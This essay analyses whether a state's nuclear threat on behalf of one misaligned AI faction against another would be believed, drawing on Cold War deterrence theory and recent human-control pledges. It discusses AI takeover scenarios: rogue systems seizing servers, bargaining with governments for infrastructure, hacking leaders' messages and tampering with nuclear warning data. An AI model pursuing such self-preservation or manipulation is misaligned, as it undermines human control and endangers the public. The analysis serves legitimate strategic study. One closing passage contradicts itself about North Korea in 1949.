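# Would a State's Nuclear Threat on Behalf of One AI Faction Be Believed?

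## What would it mean to threaten nuclear use for an AI faction?

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. States have made such threats to protect themselves and others. The United States, for example, has for decades included its nuclear weapons in its promise to defend its NATO allies. So far, the protected party has always been human. The question is what changes when it is a group of AI systems, and whether anyone would believe the threat.

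Suppose two AI factions, A and B, are in conflict. An AI faction is a group of AI systems that act together for shared goals and against another such group. Both factions are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of the humans who built or use them. Both still depend partly on human infrastructure, such as power stations, chip factories, data centres and the people who keep these running. A state, P, has nuclear weapons under human-only release, meaning that only a human can decide to launch them. P tells B that it will launch a nuclear strike if B attacks A.

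P is the patron, the nuclear-armed state that makes a threat to protect its protégé, A. B is the target, meaning the party P addresses the threat to rather than the place where a warhead would land. The two could be far apart, since B's computers might be in several countries, including P's own.

If P warned B against attacking P itself, that would be direct deterrence. P is instead attempting extended deterrence, which means preventing an attack on someone else, in this case A, by threatening to punish the attacker. Compellence is the use of a threat to make an opponent act or undo something, and scholars commonly regard it as harder to achieve than deterrence. The two are hard to separate here because A and B are already fighting. Warning B not to destroy A's main data centres is deterrence if B has not yet tried to, while demanding that B return data centres it seized last week is compellence.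 P would have to say which acts count as an attack, or its warning would shift from deterrence to compellence. The deterrent case is the main one here.

Credibility is the likelihood the target assigns to P carrying out the threat. In a government, particular officials hold a belief about this likelihood. An AI faction may have nothing that should be called a belief, but it has to plan, and in planning it will give some weight to the chance of a strike. B believes the threat, in the sense that matters here, if it plans for a strike as a serious possibility.

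Hardly anyone seems to have written about this exact question. The closest work is Cold War deterrence theory, the historical record of nuclear threats made for allies, research on the nuclear taboo (a norm among leaders and publics that nuclear use is unacceptable), and a small literature on bargaining and deterrence between humans and AI systems. The first three are about humans, so applying them to A and B is an inference that can fail wherever a faction differs from a government in what it stands to lose or how it decides.

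### How far present systems are from the scenario

Present AI systems are far from being A or B. The military systems described in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) mostly support human decisions rather than make their own. This may change quickly. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, and that people might then fail to understand or control the resulting systems. Even if people lost control, the scenario would also require two groups of AI systems with lasting and opposed goals, and a government willing to take sides between them.

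### Why a faction would want a nuclear patron

The researcher Carl Shulman described a related situation to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, though he was mostly concerned with AI systems that act together against humans. In his account, AI systems that had taken over the servers they run on would have enormous cognitive resources, but people could still physically destroy the servers. The systems would remain vulnerable until they had infrastructure that did not depend on humans, or controlled human society.

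A rival faction could exploit the same weakness. If B can attack A's data centres, through machines it controls or through human partners, A needs some way to deter the attack. Nuclear weapons would do that better than almost anything else, but only humans can authorise their release. However good A is at writing software or planning a campaign, it can obtain a nuclear threat only by getting the humans who control the weapons to make one.

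A might instead build its own deterrent. Shulman argues that an AI able to produce a sufficiently lethal biological weapon would match the superpowers in a contest of mutual destruction, and that such weapons need far less heavy equipment than nuclear ones. This is a serious objection to the idea that A would need a patron, but its strength depends on whom A wants to deter. A pathogen could deter governments because it kills people, but it would hurt B only by removing the workers B's machines still depend on, and A depends on such workers too. A nuclear strike could destroy B's machines directly. A patron is therefore most useful to A while A is strong enough to be worth protecting but not yet able to survive the loss of its data centres.

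P's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. Shulman suggests that rogue AI systems could offer advanced technology to states that had fallen behind, in exchange for physical infrastructure. He compares this with the conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the forces on the Spanish side were local groups with grievances against the existing rulers. Patel doubts that any government would be foolish enough to accept, but Shulman replies that each government would fear that another might accept first. Whether the two sides could trust such a deal is a separate problem. P might also protect A without any deal, only because P's leaders fear B more.

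### Who orders, who authenticates, who launches

The United States, where only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, is the best-documented example of human-only release. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper and describes it as based largely on policy tradition, though people often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief as its legal basis.

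The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command describes how a US president would order a launch. If sensors detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference in which military advisers assess it and explain the options. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a case containing communication equipment and a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses a plan or, if there is time, asks Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another. To authenticate the order, the president gives officers at the Pentagon a personal code from a card known as the "biscuit". Either the secretary of defense or an officer in the Pentagon's command centre can confirm that the order came from the president. Strategic Command then carries out the launch. Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control, estimated that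 land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarine missiles within fifteen, and said that nobody could reverse the order.

The president does not need anyone else's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The law also does not forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, and the laws of armed conflict require that a strike be necessary, proportionate and directed at military objectives. But the Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

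That last point matters because P's strike would almost certainly be a first use. B cannot launch nuclear weapons either, so it would have attacked A by other means. Much of the American system is designed for a president who has less than ten minutes to decide while missiles are on their way. With no warheads approaching, a president who had promised to retaliate for an attack on a faction's data centres would have hours or days to consult advisers. The procedure would permit the strike, but it would also leave plenty of time to reconsider, and lawyers would probably question the necessity of killing people to protect software.

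Requiring a human to authorize any nuclear release does not ensure that the person sees accurate information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications cites some estimates that about 250 ground, space and airborne systems support the president's authority. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options drawn up by an algorithm, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. People do sometimes resist. Messmer recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 received an alert of five incoming American missiles, judged it false and did not report an attack. But sunlight on clouds caused that alert, while P's leader might face two capable factions that both have reasons to tamper with the evidence, since A would gain if P saw an attack that never happened and B would gain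 if P missed a real one.

### The pledge to keep humans in control

The main international statement on human control of nuclear weapons dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House announced that both men saw a need to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) noted that China had never said this before. The agreement is nonbinding. American law contains a similar principle. *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control* (National Herald) cites a provision of the fiscal year 2025 defence act under which the use of AI must not compromise the practice of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear employment.

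Attempts to turn the pledge into a general rule have made little progress. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that demanded human control and oversight, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. These votes do not show that the governments want machines to launch weapons. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that when the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, its delegation objected to the prospect of a global governance regime. It may have had the same objection to the nuclear text.

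Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This appears to go further than the 2024 pledge, since it covers all military decisions, but it is weaker in form because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. On the same day Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S.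 Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which reaffirms that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but doesn't mention AI.

So in late 2026 both governments have voiced support for the principle, but neither the Chinese account nor the joint declaration restates the nuclear pledge of 2024. The two governments have also not agreed on what the principle requires. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged them to adopt a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. B would have little reason to rely on such declarations when judging P's threat. It would look at how P's system works, and above all at whether P had delegated any part of the launch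 to a machine, which could make the threat easier to believe while reducing human control.

### Can P strike, would it, and does B think so?

To strike, P needs weapons, a working chain of command and a known target. A state like the United States has the first two. The target is less certain, but Shulman observes that there are only so many giant server farms and that people can identify them. As long as B depends on such sites, P can probably hurt it. If B spread itself over many small, hidden sites, P might be unable to carry out the threat even with its whole arsenal intact.

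Whether P would strike depends on what its leader would decide after B had attacked A. In the American system, the president alone makes that decision. A leader may not know, when making the threat, whether they would carry it out, and one who sincerely intends to strike may still decline after the attack.

Deterrence depends on what B thinks P would do, so even a bluff will protect A if B believes it. If B does not believe a sincere threat, the threat will fail to protect A, and P's leader will then have to choose between a nuclear strike and a public retreat. B might judge P's intentions better than Cold War governments judged each other's, since they had to guess from speeches, troop movements and some espionage. Shulman expects AI systems with strong hacking skills to hold a great deal of secret information about the leaders they deal with. If B could read the private messages of P's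 cabinet, P would find it much harder to bluff, and a leader who meant the threat might find it easier to convince B than to convince P's own allies.

A and the other nuclear states will judge the threat for themselves and may not agree with B. If A doubts the threat, it will look for protection elsewhere or strike B first. A rival nuclear state with B's data centres on its territory could not dismiss the threat as readily as B might, because its own citizens live next to P's targets.

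## Why is a nuclear threat made for someone else hard to believe?

A government seldom has to persuade anyone that it would defend its own territory, but persuading an enemy that it would fight for someone else's is much harder. The United States worked at that problem throughout the Cold War. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling noted that no one seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American missiles would defend France. As a rough approximation, he distinguished threats to defend the homeland, which are believable even if nobody states them, from threats to defend anything abroad, which a government has to make believable.

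An enemy expects a government to defend its own country without hesitation, but to weigh the consequences before defending someone else. When Winston Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, Schelling remarks, nobody imagined that he had sat up all night checking the calculations. Britain's declaration of war over the German attack on Poland was a matter of policy, and a government can reconsider a policy. P's promise to A would also be a policy. Few people would instinctively defend a group of misaligned AI systems, so B would assume that P's leader would calculate whether to keep the promise.

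Those calculations look bad for A. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. If B attacks A anyway, the threat has already failed, and a nuclear strike will not bring A's data centres back. A strike might stop B from destroying more, but P would have to want that enough to accept the consequences. Schelling thought the Soviets would expect an American government to reconsider at this point and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

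### Doubts inside NATO

Some of the sharpest doubts came from the allies the United States had promised to protect. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records what the French president, Charles de Gaulle, told John F. Kennedy in Paris. De Gaulle said that when NATO began, the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons, so Europe naturally relied on them for its defence. By 1961 each superpower could destroy the other, and an American president would find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons. De Gaulle believed that the United States would do so only if it felt its own territory directly threatened. People usually express this doubt by asking whether Washington would trade New York for Paris, but those words do not appear in the declassified text, which still has gaps.

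Kennedy answered that defending Europe and defending the United States were the same thing, because an enemy that took over Europe's resources and manpower would be certain to defeat America. He added that American troops in Europe would make any attack there an attack on the United States. De Gaulle replied that he believed Kennedy since the president said so, but asked whether anyone could be certain. He doubted that the Soviets were convinced, or even that the Americans were. He said that in Kennedy's place, he would not know at what point he would use nuclear weapons.

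Kennedy also turned the argument on France, asking how it would convince the Germans, once it had nuclear weapons, that it would use them for Germany. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than the United States felt to France's. Both men were looking for something that would make the protégé's loss the patron's own, and A would need to find the same.

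The doubt continued after both presidencies. In Brussels in September 1979, Henry Kissinger, by then out of office, told the European allies to stop asking for strategic assurances that the United States could not possibly mean. If it did mean them, he said, it should not want to carry them out, because that would risk destroying civilization. He admitted that he had given such assurances himself. Yet Moscow never attacked Western Europe, either because a doubtful threat was enough to deter it or because it never intended to attack.

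Denis Healey, British defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, thought even a doubtful threat could deter an enemy. By his rule of thumb, it took only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. In the AI case, B corresponds to the Russians and A to the Europeans, so P's threat might hold B back and still leave A looking for other protection. But the five per cent figure suited a target that would have lost nearly everything in a nuclear war. B may have less to lose, so deterring it may take more credibility.

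### A threat that leaves something to chance

Even a five per cent chance of retaliation needs explaining, because the chance ought to be zero if no president would ever choose to sacrifice American cities for European ones. Schelling explains it in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). The patron can threaten to take steps, such as sending troops into a confrontation, that might lead to nuclear war whether or not anyone wanted it, rather than threatening to start one deliberately. A leader who would never choose certain catastrophe may well accept a small chance of one, and the enemy then faces that chance too.

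In *The Art of Commitment* Schelling writes that the United States had not specified what it would do if the Soviets attacked West Berlin, but had threatened to start a process "that may quickly get out of hand". He also argues that leaders cannot remove this danger. In October 1962 Kennedy declared that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. That contradicted his own policy of keeping the response in proportion to the attack. But Schelling says that even if Kennedy had promised restraint, a single missile exploding in North America could still have set off an all-out war, because no government can guarantee its own moderation.

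Schelling's method works only if war can start without anyone deciding on it. *RJISSF Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among historians and political scientists, identifies a strong possibility of inadvertent war as the strategy's underlying assumption, and cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning about the dangers of reasoning in abstractions. Trachtenberg studied the July crisis of 1914, the standard example of an unintended war, and concluded that the statesmen had not lost control of events. If wars rarely begin by accident, a government that claims to be risking one is closer to bluffing than Schelling allowed.

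P would find Schelling's method harder to use than Cold War governments did. Much of the danger in a Cold War crisis came from both sides having nuclear weapons, since one side's preparations could frighten the other into firing first. B has no nuclear weapons, and a human must decide to fire P's. An unplanned strike is still possible, because P's leader might act in anger or on a false report, or another nuclear state might misread P's preparations and attack. But the method works only if the accident would hurt the target. A nuclear exchange between P and another state would hurt B only by damaging the human infrastructure B relies on, and it would hurt P far more.

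### How much risk each side will accept

When both sides face the same risk of war, the outcome depends on which will tolerate more of it. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) provides a way to calculate this tolerance. Ellsberg considered a government that must either launch a surprise nuclear attack or wait, and defined its "critical risk" as the probability of being attacked at which it would find the two options equally good. The same calculation works for a government deciding whether to stand firm or give way in a crisis, where critical risk is the highest chance of nuclear war it will accept rather than give way.

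For P, let zero stand for the present situation, with A unharmed. If P gives way, it loses S, which covers everything that A's defeat would cost it. If nuclear war follows, it loses D. Suppose that standing firm brings a probability r of nuclear war, and that B backs down if war does not come. P's expected loss from standing firm is r × D, while giving way costs it S for certain. P therefore stands firm as long as r × D is less than S, or

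r < S / D

B also starts from zero, and stays there if it gives way. If it stands firm and P backs down, B gains G. If nuclear war follows, B loses L. Its expected result from standing firm is (1 − r) × G − r × L, which is better than zero as long as

r < G / (G + L)

The side with the higher ceiling should prevail, because it can raise the risk to a level the other will not accept. Each party's numbers describe how that party would choose between gambles, so they need to be consistent only within that party. Multiplying both of P's numbers by ten would leave S/D unchanged, so there is no need to compare a loss to P with a loss to B.

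Suppose that S is 30, D is 1,000, G is 40 and L is 160. P's ceiling is then 30/1,000, or 3%, and B's is 40/200, or 20%. Once the risk of war passes 3%, P would rather give way, while B will carry on until the risk reaches 20%. B would lose four times as much in a war as it could gain by winning, but the threat still fails because P cares too little about A compared with what P would lose in a nuclear war.

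If S is 500 and the other numbers stay the same, P's ceiling rises to 50% and B's stays at 20%, so B has to back down first and the threat succeeds. The two ceilings are equal when S is 200, so with these numbers the threat can succeed only if P regards the loss of A as at least a fifth as bad as a nuclear war.

De Gaulle's argument was about D. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, a nuclear war would have done it relatively little damage, so even a modest interest in Europe gave it a high ceiling. Soviet missiles raised D and lowered the ceiling. P might be in a better position than Kennedy was, because B cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. D would consist of B's non-nuclear retaliation and the reactions of other states, especially any nuclear state whose territory P had hit. If D were 100 instead of 1,000, an S of only 30 would give P a ceiling of 30%, and the threat would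 succeed.

If a 5% chance of retaliation was enough to deter Moscow, as Healey claimed, the Soviet leaders must have expected to lose at least nineteen times as much in a war as they could gain by winning. In the two cases above, B would lose only four times as much as it could gain, and the ratio could be even lower if B kept backup copies out of reach.

### What the calculation leaves out

Ellsberg made modest claims for this kind of analysis. In 1960 he called his framework "at most" a machine for asking useful questions, though he complained that policymakers rejected such models as too simple and then relied on cruder ones of their own. He was harsher after Vietnam, writing in *Coercive Diplomacy* that existing analyses left out complexities, which made their relevance to other real crises "both limited and suspect". He thought officials chose a policy that should have looked unpromising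 partly because they shared some of the models' unrealistic assumptions.

The most serious omission is uncertainty. Crises do happen, but if both sides knew all four numbers, the side that was going to lose would know it and give way before a crisis began. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990), the political scientist Robert Powell analysed models in which each side knows its own resolve but can only estimate the other's. The sides take turns choosing whether to quit or raise the risk, and each learns about the other's resolve from its willingness to continue. The more resolute side can lose, because it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and quit first.

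The threat that succeeded in the earlier case could fail if B does not know whether P's S is 30 or 500. Suppose B tests P with a limited attack on A that carries a 5% risk of nuclear war if P resists. If S is 30, P gives way and B gains 40. If S is 500, P resists, and B runs a 5% risk of losing 160 before it withdraws, an expected loss of 8. The test is worth making unless B is more than 83% sure that S is 500. So P could care a great deal about A and still fail to deter the attack, because it has no way to show how much it cares.

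B might also attack P first, a possibility left out of the choice between standing firm and giving way. This is closer to the danger Ellsberg described in 1960. His example was a proposal to station vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union but do little to blunt a well-planned Soviet surprise attack. The Soviets would therefore need less evidence of a coming American attack before they preferred to attack first. P's threat could have the same effect. The more seriously B planned for a nuclear strike by P, the more it would gain by disabling P's command system before moving against A.

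### What P would lose if A lost

For an American president, the S attached to Western Europe was large. The United States traded heavily with Europe and had military bases there, and millions of American families had European relatives or ancestors. The Soviet Union could also have turned Europe's industry against the United States. The NATO treaty raised S further, because abandoning Europe would have brought the disgrace of breaking a public promise. Schelling thought the treaty mattered less than the interests behind it. He judged that most of the commitment would remain if the treaty lapsed, because the United States could not accept the Soviets overrunning West Germany or Greece. He also doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan in quite the way it could with Britain, however many treaties it signed.

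A would be a more distant protégé than Pakistan. P's voters would have no relatives in A, and many would regard a group of misaligned AI systems as an enemy. A treaty would help less than it did in Europe, because governments have no established practice of treating promises to AI systems as binding, and opponents would say that breaking the promise was common sense.

Trade is more promising. If A ran P's power grid or supplied technology that P's rivals lacked, losing A could hurt P more than losing most human allies would. But P might hope to replace those services or buy them from B after B won. P would also place less value on anything it received from a partner it did not trust.

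Data centres are a fairly close equivalent of military bases. Schelling noticed that weapons, unlike territory, can gain the status of the homeland by being moved there. An enemy that attacked American missiles at sea could expect a milder response than one that attacked the same missiles in California. If A likewise put its main data centres inside P, with P's citizens working in them, B could not bomb them without attacking P itself. That would probably do more for S than any declaration. It would do less to protect A from a cyberattack that wiped its systems but left the buildings and workers unharmed.

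A can most plausibly offer P a shared enemy. When China attacked India in 1962, the United States had little or no formal commitment to defend India. Schelling suggests that it may still have been almost as committed as a treaty would have made it, because it wanted to restrain China and keep the confidence of other Asian governments. The commitment was "not a debt owed to the Indians". P could protect A for similar reasons of its own.

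### If B's victory would destroy P

If P's leaders believed that B would destroy P after beating A, giving way would be about as bad for P as a nuclear war, so S would be close to D. With a D of 1,000 and an S of 900, P's ceiling would be 90%, and B could match that only if it stood to gain at least nine times as much as it could lose. P would still be making the threat on A's behalf, but it would also be defending itself, so B would have far less reason to doubt the threat.

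P is not necessarily in this position just because B is misaligned. B might still need human workers after winning, or prefer a bargain to another war. P's leaders would have to be convinced that B's victory meant their destruction, and B would have to recognise that they were convinced. S would also fall again if P's leaders thought a victorious A would be just as dangerous.

B could work to keep S low. Schelling warned that the West had strengthened Soviet commitments by treating every communist country as part of the Soviet homeland. He advised the United States to treat China and North Vietnam as separate from the Soviet Union, so that Moscow would feel less obliged to fight for them. B could likewise tell P that it had no quarrel with humans, keep P's electricity running and avoid harming P's citizens when it attacked A. But if P's leaders feared B too much to be reassured, B might expect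 a strike even if it left A alone, so the threat would give it no reason to hold back.

### Does past firmness make a new threat believable?

Part of S may have little to do with A. Schelling argued that threats are interdependent: the United States had to react in one place so that the Soviets would believe it would react in another. He thought its reputation with the Soviet and Chinese leaders mattered more than its reputation with anyone else. If the United States let the Soviets have California, he suggested, they would have reason to expect that they could take Texas too. On this view, a patron can care little about a protégé and still have good reason to fight for it.

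Other scholars doubt that reputations work like this. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and drew on psychological research showing that people tend to attribute unwelcome acts to character and welcome ones to circumstances. A state that stands firm may therefore gain a reputation for resolve among its enemies, but one that backs down seldom gains one for weakness, because they think the situation forced it to. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), examined leaders' private discussions during crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. He found that they judged an opponent's threats by its power and its interests in the current dispute, and paid little attention to its record. Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western leaders went on taking his threats seriously.

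Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) with statistics on disputes between states, which showed that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later. They argued that studying records of crises misses this effect, because a state with a reputation for firmness faces fewer challenges, and a challenger that starts a crisis has already taken that reputation into account. Both findings could therefore be right, with reputation affecting whether a crisis begins and current interests affecting how it ends.

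P would have no record of defending AI systems, but if Press is right, this hardly matters. B would look at P's forces and at what P would lose if A were defeated, and decades of loyalty to human allies could not make up for a low S. Since A and B are already fighting when P makes its promise, their conflict is more like the crises Press studied than the peacetime in which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect reputation to matter most. Mercer's argument is harder to apply because it rests on a habit of human judgement that B may not share. B might instead treat P's whole history as data, much as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did.

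If Schelling is right, P's record with its human allies could help only if B put A in the same class as those allies. He said that whether a protégé counts as part of the patron depends largely on the enemy's expectations, which neither side fully controls. B could reasonably expect P's allies to forgive P for abandoning a group of misaligned AI systems, and some might be relieved. P would then lose little reputation by breaking its promise, so the promise would add little to S.

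## Can a state bind itself to carry out the threat?

A patron that cares a great deal about its protégé needs a way to show it, and one that cares less may want to change its own incentives so that it would fight anyway. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that serve these purposes. A leader ties hands by creating a cost that they bear only if they fail to follow through. This is usually an audience cost, the punishment that voters or other politicians inflict on a leader who breaks a promise. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens.

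In the earlier example, P would lose 30 if A fell and 1,000 in a nuclear war, so it gave way once the risk of war passed 3%, while B carried on until the risk reached 20%. Suppose P's leader now makes a public promise to defend A and would lose another 200 by breaking it. P would then lose 230 by giving way, so it would stand by A until the risk reached 23%, and B would have to back down first.

If P spent 200 on troops instead, its limit would stay at 3%, because the money would be gone whether P stood firm or gave way. A sunk cost like this can only reveal how much P already cares. Suppose again that B does not know whether P would lose 30 or 500 if A were defeated, and that B is considering a limited attack that carries a 5% risk of nuclear war if P resists. A patron with 30 at stake would give way and lose 30. A patron with 500 at stake would resist and run a 5% risk of losing 1,000,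 an expected loss of 50. If spending 40 on a signal would prevent the attack, only the patron with 500 at stake would gain by sending it, so B could tell from the signal which patron it faced. But the signal would have to cost between 30 and 50, and P would have to judge that range correctly.

Fearon thought that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands, even though doing so makes it harder for them to back down and makes war more likely. If P tied its hands and B attacked anyway, P would run a serious risk of nuclear war over a protégé worth only 30 to it.

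Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows, and also makes fighting more attractive later by improving the chance of winning. P could do something similar by locating B's data centres and protecting its own power grid against B's retaliation. These steps would reduce the damage P could expect to suffer if it struck B, even if its voters cared little about A. But a government that feared B would take the same steps to protect itself, so B could not infer much from them about P's intentions towards A.

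Dan Reiter (2025) doubts that leaders often follow Fearon's advice. In the introduction to *Untied Hands*, he argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear having to fight "the wrong war". They prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to stay out, and when they do tie their hands, they tie them as loosely as they can. He thinks states avoid hand-tying partly because some forms of it would work. A nuclear strike on behalf of misaligned AI systems would look to most leaders like the wrong war, so B could expect P to leave itself a way out.

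### Treaties and public promises

The best statistical evidence suggests that a nuclear state's promise protects its allies. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compiled a dataset of nuclear deployments abroad between 1950 and 2000 to test whether announcing a defence commitment is enough, or whether the nuclear state must also station weapons on its ally's territory. Countries that had a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to become targets of violent military disputes. Stationing nuclear weapons there as well made no detectable difference. Fuhrmann (2014) concluded that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was particularly weak.

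This favours hand-tying, since a treaty puts the patron's reputation at stake while a deployment is mostly a sunk cost. But patrons do not choose allies or deployment sites at random. If they send weapons to the countries in most danger, those countries may be attacked as often as others even though the weapons deter some attacks. A defence pact also brings conventional forces, which could explain some of its effect.

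Reiter explains differently why pacts deter. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that a member can stay out of a war without violating the treaty. The NATO treaty, for example, obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary". He thinks alliances matter mainly because they let armed forces plan and train together in peacetime, which makes the allies stronger. If he is right, a declaration from P would do little for A unless the two also prepared to fight together. A might be very good at such planning, but to benefit from this, P would have to let a misaligned system into its military planning.

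P could at least make its promise explicit. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked 800 British adults to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. When Putin only warned NATO not to attack his forces, 35% thought he would probably use a nuclear weapon if it did. When he explicitly threatened to use one, 56% thought so, and support for defying him fell from 54% to 45%. Members of Parliament reacted much less strongly. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from about 34% to 39%.

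An explicit promise is also harder for a leader to break. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey experiment in which Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf found that Americans punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not for abandoning ambiguous ones. P would therefore do best to name A, list the attacks it would respond to and say that the response would be nuclear.

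An AI protégé would probably weaken this effect, since many voters would think that the promise itself had been the mistake. Research on audience costs by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz also suggests that leaders can justify backing down by pointing to new information. P's leader could point to evidence that A had deceived P, and if A was misaligned, such evidence might really exist.

A legislature might be a better audience than the public. If it ratified a treaty with A, its members would share the embarrassment of breaking it, so A should prefer a ratification vote to a speech by the leader. But the debate would show B how many members opposed the treaty, and even those who voted for it would probably punish a leader more for launching a nuclear strike on A's behalf than for letting A lose.

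P's words might be credible even if no voter cared about A. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2024) argues that an outside state's statements in support of a protégé can be credible even if the state gives up nothing to make them, because they affect how the protégé behaves. If P promises to support A, A may refuse a compromise it would otherwise have accepted, and war with B becomes more likely. A patron that wanted to stay out of such a war would have good reason to keep quiet, so B can learn something from P's decision to speak.

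This works only if P would be sorry to see A take the risk. Cold War patrons usually wanted their protégés to survive, but P might regard both factions as dangerous and be content for them to destroy each other. It could then encourage A with promises it did not intend to keep. B would have to work out whether P wanted A to win or just to fight.

### The guarantee to Europe in 2025 and 2026

The American guarantee to Europe is backed by a treaty signed in 1949, decades of joint exercises and much shared history, yet the United States still has to reassure its allies regularly. When asked about his commitment to the treaty's mutual-defence clause on his way to a NATO summit in June 2025, Donald Trump said that it depended on your definition. The wording of the clause leaves room for that answer, as we would expect from Reiter's argument.

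European governments have tried to add guarantees of their own. Britain and France built nuclear weapons during the Cold War because they doubted the American commitment, according to CISAC's *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (2014). In March 2025 Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on whether French weapons should protect other European countries, but insisted that the decision to use them would remain with the French president. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France said that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. In March 2026 Macron went further and announced that French nuclear-capable aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries, but he again ruled out sharing the decision to fire.

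All these statements leave the patron a choice. The Northwood Declaration promises a response but does not specify a nuclear one, and Macron kept the final decision for himself and his successors. De Gaulle doubted Kennedy's promise to protect France, and France is now trying to persuade its neighbours to believe a similar one. If governments with this much in common have to keep renewing their assurances, P could hardly convince A with a single treaty. Each election in P could bring in a leader who had never made the promise and might have campaigned against it.

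### Tripwires

Fuhrmann and Sechser's results suggest that moving nuclear weapons close to A's data centres would do little to make P's threat more believable. P's missiles could reach B from elsewhere, and putting warheads near a misaligned AI would create a new danger.

Troops may be different. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, studied American allies since the Second World War and found that deterrence was stronger when a larger share of American military capability was on an ally's territory. Deterrence failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside the ally's borders. They argue that forces on an ally's territory show commitment, while forces offshore leave the United States free to stay out, which makes its intentions uncertain.

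But troops on the spot can also fight, so it is hard to tell whether they deter by showing commitment or by making an attack less likely to succeed. Schelling emphasised commitment. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, and his answer to what such troops could do was "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it almost impossible for an American president to stay out of the war. A force that serves this purpose is called a tripwire.

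Reiter and Poast reject this account in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They argue that a small force will not stop an attacker from seizing its objective and digging in, and that the patron may decide the dead soldiers do not justify a larger war to drive the attacker out. In their view, a deployment has to be large enough to shift the local balance of power. One of their cases is the successful American effort to deter North Korea in 1949. The last American combat troops left South Korea in June of that year. About 500 military advisers stayed, but this small American presence did not deter North Korea from invading a year later.

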